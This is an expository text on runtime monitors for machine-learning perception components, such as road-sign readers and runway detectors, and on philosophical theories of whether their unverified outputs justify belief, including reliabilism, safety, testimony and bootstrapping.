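# Runtime Self-Monitoring of Learned Components and Whether Their Outputs Are Justified

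## What a runtime monitor checks, and what it means for an output to be justified

A runtime monitor observes part of a computer system in operation and raises an alarm when a check fails. Engineers have long fitted monitors to control software and machinery, and now also fit them to learned components. These are parts of a system, such as an image classifier or a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A learned component has no complete specification to test it against in advance, and it can give a wrong answer with high confidence. For these reasons, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes safety measures taken before deployment as often insufficient and presents monitoring during operation as a further safeguard.

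A runtime monitor can often detect signs of a problem in how a learned component produced an output, but it usually cannot determine whether the output is true. How far the absence of an alarm justifies relying on the output is therefore partly a question for engineering and partly one for the theory of knowledge.

Suppose a car's camera photographs a round road sign. A neural network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer outputs the label "speed limit 80". A monitor holds a record, built from the training images, of the internal activity that normally accompanies each label, and it compares the activity for this image with that record. SelfChecker, a monitor for image classifiers, works roughly like this. If the activity fits the record, the car adopts the new limit. If it doesn't, the monitor raises an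 alarm and the system halts, meaning that it withholds an output or stops an action, and usually hands over to a fallback or a person. Here the car might keep to the previous, lower limit and alert the driver.

Suppose the sign really shows 30. The car does not have this correct label, and would not need a classifier if it did. Ferreira and colleagues note that engineers call this lack of a correct answer to compare against the "oracle problem", and that the usual remedy is to record the images and label them afterwards. While the car is moving, the monitor can check only for indications of error.

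### Inconsistency, unfamiliarity and error

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) writes f for the learned component and Ω for the function that gives the true answer to every input. The scope of f is the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect monitor returns 0 (accept) for every input inside the scope and 1 (reject) for every input outside it. The scope is specific to f, so retraining f will probably change both the scope and the perfect monitor.

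Nobody can build the perfect monitor directly from this definition, so practical monitors use substitutes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the scope is purely theoretical, because drawing its boundary would require the true answer for every possible input. In a task with only two possible answers, a perfect monitor would amount to a perfect classifier, because one could reverse the answer at every alarm.

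One substitute is to check for inconsistency, by comparing two or more signals that should agree and raising an alarm when they do not. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare the decisions implied by different layers of a network, monitors that make small changes to the input and look for a change in the answer, and video monitors that flag an object that keeps appearing and disappearing between frames. Such a check can reveal an error but cannot rule one out. If one layer points to 30 and the next to 80, at least one of them is wrong. If all of them point to 80, they may all be right, or mud on the sign may have made the 3 look like an 8 from the first layer onwards. The latter is a shared failure, in which the component makes an error and the monitor misses it.

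Another substitute is unfamiliarity. The monitor checks whether an input resembles the component's training data, and rejects it as out-of-distribution if it does not. Dario and colleagues give a simple version for a network that finds runways in photographs taken during landing. They compute four properties of each training image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), and their monitor flags any new image with an extreme value on one of the four. Because this check ignores the network's output, it can reject a correct output when the network generalises well to an unusual image, and it can accept a wrong one when the network mislabels an image that looks like its training data, as Guérin and colleagues explain. Unfamiliarity guarantees an error only when the true answer is not one the component can give, as when a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is shown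 a frog.

A monitor can also check whether the system is operating under the conditions engineers designed it for. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues' monitor uses position and attitude data to test whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone that the design assumes, for instance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track. Engineers can verify the monitor itself because it applies a written rule to measured quantities. However, the rule cannot detect an error the network makes well inside the cone.

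Verifying an output, by contrast, means establishing that it is correct, and in self-verification the system does this by its own means. A program that factors a large number can multiply the factors together and compare the product with the original number. No comparable operation exists for the road sign. Passing a consistency check removes one reason for doubt but does not establish that f(x) = Ω(x).

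The term *out-of-model-scope* is used in two senses, so readers need to check which is meant when a monitor is said to "detect out-of-model-scope inputs". Guérin and colleagues use it to mean that the prediction is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for an input that fails to activate the internal features on which the network's final stage relies. The paper starts from guidance by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the internal representation between them. The proposal addresses a real danger, that a clean image can yield a confident number with no proper internal basis. But a prediction can lack internal support and still be right, or have plenty of support and be wrong. A lack of internal support is therefore one more sign of error, whereas the sense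 used by Guérin and colleagues describes the errors that a monitor is meant to detect.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whatever indicator it uses, the monitor either passes or halts an output, and the output is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for a car that encounters 1,000 road signs and misreads 50.

| | Monitor passes it | Monitor halts it |
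|---|---|---|
| Output correct (950) | 855 | 95 |
| Output wrong (50) | 10 | 40 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor catches, in this example 40 of 50, or 80%. Some papers call it coverage. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Availability is the share of requests (or of time) in which the system delivers its service instead of halting, here 865 of 1,000, or 86.5%. The residual error is the share of wrong outputs among those that the monitor lets through, here 10 of 865, or about 1.2%.

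For anyone relying on a passed output, the number that matters is the residual error, which the detection rate does not determine. If fog raises the number of misread signs from 50 to 200 while the monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate stay the same, the monitor passes 40 wrong labels and 720 correct ones, and the residual error rises to about 5.3%.

These figures usually depend on a threshold. The monitor computes a score for how suspicious an output looks, and the designer chooses the score at which the monitor stops the output. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also stops more correct outputs. A monitor that stops every output has a detection rate of 100%, but it is useless because it lets no correct outputs through. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether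 or not the input resembles the training data.

Published measures do not always use the same denominator. Dario and colleagues report a *safety gain* for the dangerous images that the monitor filters out, a *residual hazard* for the dangerous images that it accepts, and an *availability cost* for the safe images that it rejects. Despite the similar name, residual hazard differs from residual error because its denominator is not the set of accepted outputs. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as wrong. This is simple for a road-sign label, which is either right or wrong, but a box that a network draws around a runway is always slightly off. Dario and colleagues count a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area that the two cover, is at least 0.7, while most applications require 0.5. Ferreira and colleagues observe that every steering angle a network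 predicts contains some error, so what counts as a failure depends entirely on the threshold the evaluator chooses.

### Self-monitoring and independent monitoring

The monitor in the road-sign example uses the internal states of the network whose answer it checks. This is self-monitoring, which uses a component's own internal states, repeated outputs or judgements. An independent monitor uses other sensors, data or methods. A map that stores the legal limit for each stretch of road would be an independent monitor of the sign reader, since mud on the sign does not change the map.

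Ferreira and colleagues make a similar-sounding but different distinction. In their "internal" mechanisms, engineers design or train the component itself to indicate its own failures, while their "external" mechanisms are separate modules added to the component. A separate module that reads the network's hidden layers is external in their sense, but it is still self-monitoring because all its evidence about the sign comes through the network. Justification depends much more on where the evidence comes from than on who built the module or when.

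Independence also comes in degrees. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), an overview of self-monitoring in AI, describes several sources of what psychologists call cues, which are quick indications that something may be wrong. In one approach, engineers train additional networks for the same task on the same data, and another module learns which disagreements tend to accompany an error. Although the additional networks have different architectures, a gap in the shared training data, such as a lack of muddy signs, may affect all of them.

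Independent evidence is often hard to get. A laser scanner can check whether a network has placed an obstacle at the right distance, but it cannot read a number painted on a disc. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that checks against other sensors work mainly for tasks that involve geometry and cannot adequately monitor pure classification. This is a large part of why self-monitoring is appealing, since the network's internal states are always available.

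### Switching to a fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system responds to it sensibly. The common design pairs the learned component with a simpler fallback and lets the monitor switch between them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this idea to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, high-assurance controller protects a more capable one that engineers trust less.

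ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number F3269, turns the idea into an industry standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM is an international standards organisation. The standard's name for the method is run-time assurance, and the method serves as an alternative or a supplement to assurance at design time. The part under supervision is the *complex function*, which may be a neural network or any other part that has not gone through accepted aerospace development practice. Around it the designer places four components:

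- an input manager, which checks incoming data for validity and mutual consistency;
- a safety monitor, which continuously evaluates the complex function, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both;
- a switch, which connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any time;
- one or more recovery functions, which generate commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

The designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. The complex function is in control while behaviour stays within the threshold. When behaviour crosses it, the monitor selects a recovery function, and control may return to the complex function if its behaviour becomes acceptable again. If the recovery function does not keep the aircraft inside the outer bounds, the architecture has failed. The standard therefore limits operation to situations that both a monitor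 and a recovery function cover. It also directs designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate, to prevent rapid switching between functions, and not to use the architecture as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) sketches a runtime monitor and fallback for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. Among other checks, the monitor raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for about ten seconds. The aircraft can then switch to dead reckoning, which estimates position from past speed and direction, or stop and contact a remote operator.

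An appendix to F3269 applies the scheme to a ground collision avoidance system of the type that US Air Force F-16s carry, treating the pilot as the complex function. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent, then switches to an autopilot that steers the aircraft clear, and afterwards returns control to the pilot. It needs only the state of the aircraft and the shape of the terrain, and does not assess the pilot's reasoning.

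The architecture suits that example unusually well because the danger can be measured without consulting the pilot and a safe manoeuvre exists. It suits the road sign example less well. Ferreira and colleagues point out that systems that depend on camera perception often have no simple fallback that works without a learned component, so designers resort to a human driver or the emergency brake. The driver may not react in time, and braking hard on a motorway creates a danger of its own.

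### Two questions of justification

If the car's display shows 80 and no alarm has sounded, is the passenger justified in believing that the limit is 80? And is the manufacturer justified in telling a regulator that the system reads signs reliably? The passenger's belief is about one output, but the manufacturer's claim is about a rate over many outputs in stated conditions. Justifying that claim requires a record of the images, labels that someone added afterwards, and a count of the four outcomes.

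These questions may have different answers. If the system's residual error is very low but nobody has ever measured it, the passenger may well be justified already under process reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The manufacturer is not yet entitled to the claim, because it has no record to show. In the opposite case, the manufacturer has an excellent record from many thousands of signs, but the passenger can see through the windscreen that snow covers half of this one. The record still supports the claim about the system, but the passenger has good reason to doubt the output.

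ASTM F3269 defines something as "assured" when sufficient evidence exists that it has met an acceptable level of rigour. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must meet this standard. The complex function remains "unassured" even while it flies the aircraft, and a long run without alarms does not by itself make it assured. The designer can defend before an aviation authority the claim that the aircraft will stay within its bounds. That claim can be well founded even when nobody has adequate grounds for believing any particular output of the neural network.

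## Philosophical arguments about outputs that are reliable but unverified

A passenger who reads "speed limit 80" on a car's display cannot say how the network arrived at that label, and nobody has compared it with the sign. If a justified belief needs reasons that the believer can state, the passenger has few to give. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how it came about, not on whether the believer can state reasons for it.

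### Process reliabilism and the monitor that nobody consults

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains Goldman's starting point with a man called Arthur. Arthur is justified in believing two things from which a third follows, but he comes to believe the third by wishful thinking. His belief in the third is unjustified because his two justified beliefs played no part in producing it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if the process that caused it produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. He left the required proportion vague, but it can be lower than 100% and must be well above 50%.

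Process reliabilism does not require the believer to know that the process behind a belief is reliable. This makes the theory attractive for opaque systems, but it also provoked an early objection. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thought the belief plainly unjustified, yet it seems to count as justified under process reliabilism. A passenger whose car has an excellent sign reader, made by a company that has published nothing about it, is in a similar position. Goldman later suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of processes they already approve or disapprove of, and that clairvoyance resembles processes they disapprove of. That may explain the verdict on Norman, but it doesn't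 settle the passenger's case, because reading a neural network's label is too new to have a secure place on most people's lists.

A reliable process can produce a belief that the believer should later give up. Suppose Alice sees a red vase in good light, and a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. Even if the friend is wrong, Alice's belief no longer seems justified. Goldman dealt with such cases by adding that a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available and would not have held the belief had she used that process as well.

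Goldman's clause applies to a monitor that nobody consults. In the invented example of 1,000 road signs, the monitor halted 135 labels, of which 95 were correct. A driver who has hidden the alarms and believes every label could instead believe only the labels that the monitor passes, which is a reliable process. That process would have prevented the driver from believing the 135 halted labels, so under the clause those beliefs are unjustified, including the 95 that are true. It would not have changed the driver's beliefs about the other 865 signs, so those are justified even though the driver never looked at the monitor.

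This result depends on what counts as "available". An alarm one tap away on the display surely counts, but a check that the manufacturer runs overnight on recorded images probably does not. The clause also has trouble when something discredits the alarm. If a mechanic has told the driver that a loose cable is causing this week's alarms, the driver may be entitled to believe the label, even though consulting the monitor alone would have prevented the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor with the general point that the clause works badly in cases where one reason for doubt defeats another.

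Some reliabilists drop the clause and instead treat disregarding the contrary evidence as part of the process. On this view, after her friend speaks, Alice is using vision while disregarding testimony that her vision is misleading, which is less reliable than vision alone. A driver who sees an alarm and believes the label anyway would be using the process "accept the label despite the alarm", which in the example is right 95 times in 135, or about 70%. Goldman's threshold is too vague to settle whether 70% is enough.

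### Reliability without looking inside

Goldman was writing about human minds. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied his idea to scientific simulations and called it computational reliabilism. They were addressing what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is right. According to *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026), Durán and Formanek define computational reliabilism as the view that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Durán has since extended the view to machine learning.

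Computational reliabilism adds a demand that Goldman's theory does not make. Whoever relies on the system should also be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program does what its designers intended and whether its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which examines how results hold up when assumptions or conditions change;
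- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

All four lie largely outside the program's inner workings, so an engineer could defend a sign reader on these grounds without being able to explain any of its labels. The theory therefore applies to both questions from the road-sign example, the passenger's about one label and the manufacturer's about a rate.

A runtime monitor can contribute to the third source only if someone later labels the recorded images, because a log without alarms looks the same whether the component worked or the component and monitor failed together. A monitor that reads the network's hidden layers leaves the network opaque and adds another computational process, often a learned one. Anyone who relies on the monitor needs grounds for thinking that this process is reliable too.

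Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but think its first version located reliability in the wrong place, because a belief results from both a computation and a person's reading of it. They discuss a rescue robot, built in a German project called KIARA, whose screen may show "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows how such scores arise will be more careful. The computation is the same, but the resulting beliefs may differ in reliability. The robot's radiation map currently covers only radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one. Durán has since written that the relevant process includes both the algorithm and how people design, use and maintain it, although Schmidt and Blatt say he does not work out the consequences.

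They also object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold, and they argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes. They borrow a well-known pair of cases in which a man puts off a deposit on a Friday because he remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open. If it would ruin him, they hesitate to say so and expect him to check. Philosophers dispute whether stakes can affect knowledge, and a purist can say that the man knows equally well in both cases but has more reason to check in the second. Both views give the designer of a monitor much the same requirement, which is a lower residual error where mistakes do more harm.

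Ordinary users can rarely assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems the developers foresee. This proposal still requires some transparency, because a certifier who knows nothing about the system's inner workings cannot tell what kinds of error to look for.

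### Where reliability may not be enough

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), Smart, James and colleagues are sympathetic to reliabilism as an account of belief. They argue that people who rely on machine learning already accept it implicitly, and that demands for explanation are often misplaced when the purpose is only to justify belief. They compare a classifier to an expert bird-watcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher at once but cannot describe the mental steps. The expert's belief, unlike a novice's lucky guess, is justified because the expert's way of identifying birds is reliable.

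Smart and colleagues object that a justified belief may not justify an action. In medicine or criminal justice, deploying a model can seriously harm people, and its reliability does not by itself make the deployment morally acceptable. They call for robust human processes around the model's outputs, which they describe as a moral "wrapper". A reliabilist can agree, because reliabilism is not a theory of right action. In practice, though, the justification of beliefs and of actions is hard to separate. People who object to how an algorithm treated them often object that it used the wrong features, which is a complaint about the grounds for the output as well as about fairness.

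Smart and colleagues also warn that a model is reliable only within a limited domain, and they compare this to how dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. The method works well wherever there is no oil, but oil polarises light much more strongly than water does, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and become stuck. A monitor that checked only the strength of the polarisation would not prevent this error, because oil would pass the check more easily than a pond.

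### The range over which to count

The reliability of a process is the share of its outputs that are correct, so measuring it requires choosing which cases to count. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing them the generality problem. In the standard example, Smith sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple near his house. His process can be described as perception, as vision, or as the visual recognition of maples in sunshine, and each description gives a different ratio. The ratio also depends on the period chosen. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts have improved, so believing the forecast is a more reliable process now than it was twenty years ago.

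Whether a learned component counts as reliable can depend on which inputs are counted. An image classifier will label any grid of pixels, and most possible grids are meaningless static, so almost every classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs. Restricting the count to realistic photographs does not make it reliable, because familiar vehicles in unfamiliar poses can produce absurd labels. Yet the same classifier may be excellent on the images it usually receives. Accuracy can also differ between groups of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender were right about 99% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but as little as about 65% of the time for darker-skinned women. It is therefore hard to name one accuracy figure that a user could rely on to decide whether to believe the next result.

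A natural response is to describe the process more narrowly, as "believing this system about lighter-skinned men". Several theories of how to classify processes rule this out because they classify them by what happens in the believer's mind, and the user reads the screen in the same way whoever is in the photograph. James Beebe's theory does allow narrower descriptions, because it divides a process by every factor that affects how often it yields true beliefs, until no such factor remains. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson reply that this division may always continue until one class contains only true results and another only false ones. Every true belief would then count as reliably formed. For example, a person who adds instead of multiplying gets 2 × 2 right, but we should not conclude that adding is a reliable way to multiply twos.

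Another approach keeps the broad description of the process but measures reliability only over cases with similar input and the same kind of content as the one being assessed. To assess a label of "80" on a wet evening, one would count both the wet-evening signs that the network labels 80 and those that truly show 80, so that missed signs are included. The success must also not be accidental, for example because training adjusted the network to such signs. How similar the cases must be is unsettled. Too narrow a range makes lucky successes look reliable, while too wide a range lets irrelevant failures distort the measurement.

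An input monitor offers some practical help here, because engineers set its boundary before anyone counts the errors. "Believing the label when the input monitor accepts the image" is therefore a process with a definite range that wasn't chosen afterwards to fit the successes. But the boundary may be in the wrong place. A monitor that checks brightness and contrast could accept nearly all the faces in a set of good photographs, and the gap between 99% and 65% would then fall entirely within its range.

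### The right answer for the right reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a high ratio of correct outputs, even over the right cases, is too weak a standard for trust. His main example is a hospital's program for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, which differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders. The program learned to use that space to tell the two groups apart. Its outputs could be mostly correct, but for a bad reason, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

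Vandenburgh concludes that users should trust a program only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. On a widely held view, knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. In terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been, a belief is safe if it is true in all nearby worlds in which the person still holds it. Similarly, a classifier's output is safe if it is correct in all similar situations in which the classifier gives that output. If a program reports Covid because of the position a patient is lying in, and an uninfected patient could easily have been lying in that position, then even its correct reports are unsafe.

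Many runtime monitors test something other than safety. A monitor that makes small changes to an image and looks for a change in the label checks whether f(x′) = f(x) for inputs x′ close to x. If nearby worlds are treated as nearby inputs, safety requires that the true answers Ω(x′) and Ω(x) agree whenever f(x′) = f(x) for these inputs. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. In a hospital with many SARS patients, its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis. The output would still pass the monitor's test because it is perfectly stable. Stability is a good sign while the true answer stays the same, but if the true answer changes, an unchanged output is an error. Treating nearby worlds as nearby inputs also has limits, since moving a patient a few centimetres hardly changes the world but changes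 most of the pixels.

Inspecting the reasons behind an output can also produce false alarms. Vandenburgh gives the example of a small model that takes two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report x. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. The calculation uses y, which is irrelevant, but the answer is right in all four cases. A monitor that halted the model whenever an irrelevant input affected the internal calculation would raise only false alarms here.

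According to Vandenburgh, safety depends on whether adversarial attacks are likely where the system operates, not on whether the system can resist every conceivable trick. An adversary can often change an image's label by altering the image imperceptibly. People would likewise mistake a mule painted with stripes for a zebra, but they still know a zebra when they see one at an ordinary zoo.

Reliabilists can answer that safety is a condition on knowledge, while Goldman's theory was about justification, so a user of the Covid program might be justified in believing its output without knowing that it is true. Some also hold that reliance on an odd feature matters only if it leads to errors in practice. This answer is weaker if nobody has measured the error rate in the new hospital, because the odd feature is then a good reason to expect errors there.

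### Tying justification to the training data

All these accounts judge a single output by a property of the process that produced it. In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) start from the output instead. They treat a network's label as its "belief" and look for support for it among the training examples, on the grounds that high average accuracy is insufficient evidence about a particular image.

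The method works on a few chosen layers of the network, usually one near the input and one near the output. In each layer i it finds the training examples whose internal activity lies within a distance ε of the activity for the new input x, and collects their labels in a set Sᵢ(x). The justified labels J(x) are the union of these sets, unless one of them is empty, in which case J(x) is empty too. The system then compares J(x) with the label f(x) that the network actually gave, and attaches one of three statements to it:

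- "I know", if f(x) is the only label in J(x);
- "I may know", if J(x) contains f(x) and at least one other label;
- "I don't know", if J(x) does not contain f(x).

For the sign labelled 80, the output would be "I know" if all nearby examples show 80, "I may know" if they are a mixture of 80s and 30s, and "I don't know" if there are none. The result depends heavily on ε. If ε is tiny, no example counts as nearby and every answer is "I don't know". If it is huge, every input has nearby examples from all classes and every answer is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the ε that gives the largest share of "I know".

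They tested the method on a standard set of German road-sign images, using a network with an accuracy of 97.4%. With the fixed distance ε, the system output "I know" for 48.8% of ordinary test images and was right about 99.9% of those. But the network was also right on 95% of the images for which the system did not output "I know". If the car halted whenever that output was missing, its false alarm rate would be about 50%. A much simpler monitor that accepts a label when the network's confidence score is high enough did about equally well on this image set.

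The two monitors differed once the researchers deliberately altered the images to fool the network. The confidence monitor still accepted 63% of the labels, while the monitor based on training data accepted 14%, but only 1.5% of the labels the latter accepted were correct. On a set of handwritten digits, the training-data monitor accepted almost none of the altered images.

Virani and colleagues deliberately define knowledge as justified belief, without requiring truth. "I know" therefore means only that the label has passed a consistency check against the training examples the network places nearby. They consider the most serious difficulty to be getting distance to match meaning. Two images can have similar pixel values but show different things. Distance tracks meaning better in the deeper layers, but an attack has already influenced those layers.

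### Must a hearer monitor a speaker?

None of these theories requires a user to monitor. Philosophers have debated such a requirement for decades in the case of testimony, meaning what people learn by being told. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) reviews this debate, which concerns only human speakers and hearers.

Tyler Burge takes the permissive side, holding that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. On his view, they need not check the speaker first, just as they need not check their eyesight before believing what they see. A person can have this entitlement without being able to explain it. It rests on a presumption that whoever presents an intelligible message as true is a rational source.

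Elizabeth Fricker calls such views a charter for the gullible. She holds that a hearer must always monitor the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. This monitoring need not be deliberate, as long as the hearer would notice such signs and respond if they were present. Sanford Goldberg illustrates the point with Polyanna, who believes everything she is told. Even if she talks only to honest, competent people one day and has no reason for doubt, Goldberg considers her beliefs unjustified, because she would have believed what she was told even if she had had such a reason. He suggests that ordinary hearers meet his requirement by constantly, and mostly unconsciously, comparing what they hear with what they already believe.

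The driver who hides the alarms resembles Polyanna. Goldberg's requirement is stricter than Goldman's clause, which counts against the driver only on the 135 occasions when the monitor would have raised an alarm. If Goldberg's requirement applied to machines, it would count against all 1,000 beliefs.

Neither side's view clearly carries over to machines. Burge's presumption of a rational source fits a neural network poorly, since a classifier does not present a label as true the way a speaker does. Fricker's signs of dishonesty have no clear counterpart either, although signs of incompetence do. A monitor that reads hidden layers is rather like a hearer who watches for hesitation, and one that compares a label with a stored map is like a hearer who checks a report against her existing beliefs.

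### The redundancy challenge

Herbert argues that a reliabilist has no good reason to require monitoring. He starts from the reliabilist's own assumption that a process contributes to justification only by tending to produce true beliefs. He adds that this tendency depends on the environment, so vision is reliable in daylight but not in thick fog.

Herbert then argues that the great majority of what people say is true, because societies have a norm of telling the truth. People who break it risk resentment, loss of reputation and exclusion, and most have absorbed it so thoroughly that they feel guilty about lying even when nobody could find out. Lies and errors still occur, but a hearer who accepts everything will mostly acquire true beliefs. Herbert compares this to drawing marbles blindfold from a jar with 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Inspecting each marble would also yield mostly red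 ones, but the inspection is unnecessary, and he considers monitoring testimony redundant in the same sense.

Experiments on lie detection support a further step. In the typical experiment, students watch short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge each clip. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's review of 384 research samples found accuracy within a few points of 50%. Timothy Levine and colleagues used sequences in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the statements were honest and found that accuracy rose with the share of honest statements, as one would expect if viewers tend to call most statements true. Herbert uses a point from Kourken Michaelian to answer the possible objection that the usual experiments contain too many lies and that monitoring works well in ordinary life. If speakers are honest often enough for monitoring to be reliable, they are honest often enough for blind trust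 to be reliable as well.

The best reply open to a reliabilist is that monitoring makes a reliable process more reliable. Herbert grants this for the sake of argument, but says it shows only that monitoring is preferable, not that it is necessary. For example, if Katya tells Fatima that she ate pasta three nights ago, checking Katya's food diary would be safer, but Fatima surely knows what Katya ate without checking it. Monitoring would be necessary only if a belief had to come from the most reliable process available to be justified. Under that rule, if someone began selling glasses that outperformed ordinary eyesight, nobody could know anything by looking without them. Similarly, nobody carrying a phone could know anything by mental arithmetic.

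Herbert concludes that those who think Polyanna lacks knowledge may be right, but that they need a reason other than reliability, such as a requirement that her beliefs be rational or that she show intellectual virtue. He mentions Goldman's clause only as a relative of the "most reliable process" rule, but it is a stronger objection to the claim that monitoring is redundant than that suggests. Under the clause, an available monitor that would have raised an alarm about a belief removes its justification, even if accepting everything is reliable. Monitoring is therefore redundant only for beliefs that would not have raised an alarm.

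### The redundancy challenge applied to a learned component

Herbert's premise is about human speakers, so applying his argument to learned components goes beyond what he claims. The corresponding premise is that most of a component's outputs are correct in the setting where people use it. The social pressures that support Herbert's premise don't act on a learned component. Training does push a network toward correct outputs, by adjusting it until they match the labels on its training examples, but only for inputs like those examples. The feature a Covid detector depended on may be absent at a new hospital, whereas the norm of honesty still applies to a speaker who moves to a new town.

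The premise is therefore an empirical claim about each component in each setting, and it is sometimes true. The road-sign network that Virani and colleagues used was right on 97.4% of ordinary test images. If 97% is reliable enough, a driver can accept every label, and the monitor adds nothing that a reliabilist needs. If 99% is required, accepting every label falls short, while accepting only the "I know" labels meets the requirement but gives the driver a label for fewer than half the signs. Whether the monitor is redundant depends on a threshold that reliabilism does not specify.

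Outputs can also be almost worthless even when a high share of them are correct. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that hardly ever reports it will be right nearly all the time, whatever it has learned. Trusting that program blindly counts as reliable, but a negative result provides almost no information about whether a particular patient has the disease.

Virani and colleagues report results for deliberately altered inputs that can test the further claim that monitoring is reliable only where blind trust is reliable too. The claim holds for the altered road signs, where blind trust would have been right about 8% of the time and trusting only the "I know" labels would have been right 1.5% of the time. It fails for a set of artificial time series. The network was right on about 57% of the altered series, which is too low for blind trust, but it was right on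 94% of the third that the system labelled "I know". A monitor based on the network's own confidence did not help on the same data, since only 56% of the labels it accepted were correct.

These results suggest that Michaelian's point reflects people's poor ability to spot liars rather than a general truth about monitoring. A monitor can make an unreliable source usable if it catches enough of the errors under the conditions that cause them. Whether it does is an empirical question, which a later chapter on probability models treats quantitatively.

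### Monitoring as part of the process

Michaelian takes a more favourable view of monitoring when the source is a person's own memory. Memory supplies both accurate and inaccurate information, so a person has to decide which to believe. On his account, retrieval produces a belief only after a second stage of metacognition, the mind's monitoring and control of its own processes. This stage uses cues from the retrieval to determine whether the person endorses what came up. Because the belief results from both stages, a reliabilist should assess both together by measuring the reliability of what people endorse rather than of everything that comes to mind. For a learned component with a monitor, the corresponding measure is the residual error, which is the error that remains after monitoring.

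Frise instead uses the psychology of metacognition to defend evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. He argues that in ordinary cases of remembering, metacognition gives people evidence for what they recall, as evidentialism predicts, while process reliabilism makes no comparably definite prediction. If he is right, monitoring matters because it gives the believer evidence, and Herbert's challenge does not apply to that role.

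Both accounts concern human memory. If Frise's approach were applied to the passenger, the monitor's silence would be evidence about the sign. The silence supports the label only to the extent that the monitor is more likely to stay silent when the label is right than when it is wrong. A passenger who has no idea whether the monitor works this way gains very little from its silence.

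## Whether a source can establish its own reliability

A passenger who knows nothing about her car's sign reader might hope to learn how reliable it is by using it. She has no list of the true speed limits, so she can only watch the display. Philosophers have debated since 2000 whether anyone can learn a source's reliability this way. Their standard example is a fuel gauge.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

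Jonathan Vogel devised the example as an objection to process reliabilism. Roxanne's car has an excellent fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is any good. In the version that Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, gives, she cannot see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently. On the first day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full", as she can see.
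2. The tank is full, because she believes the gauge.
3. The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the gauge is right today.

The next day the gauge reads "¼". She believes the tank is a quarter full and counts a second success. After ten days she has counted ten successes and no errors, and she concludes the gauge is reliable.

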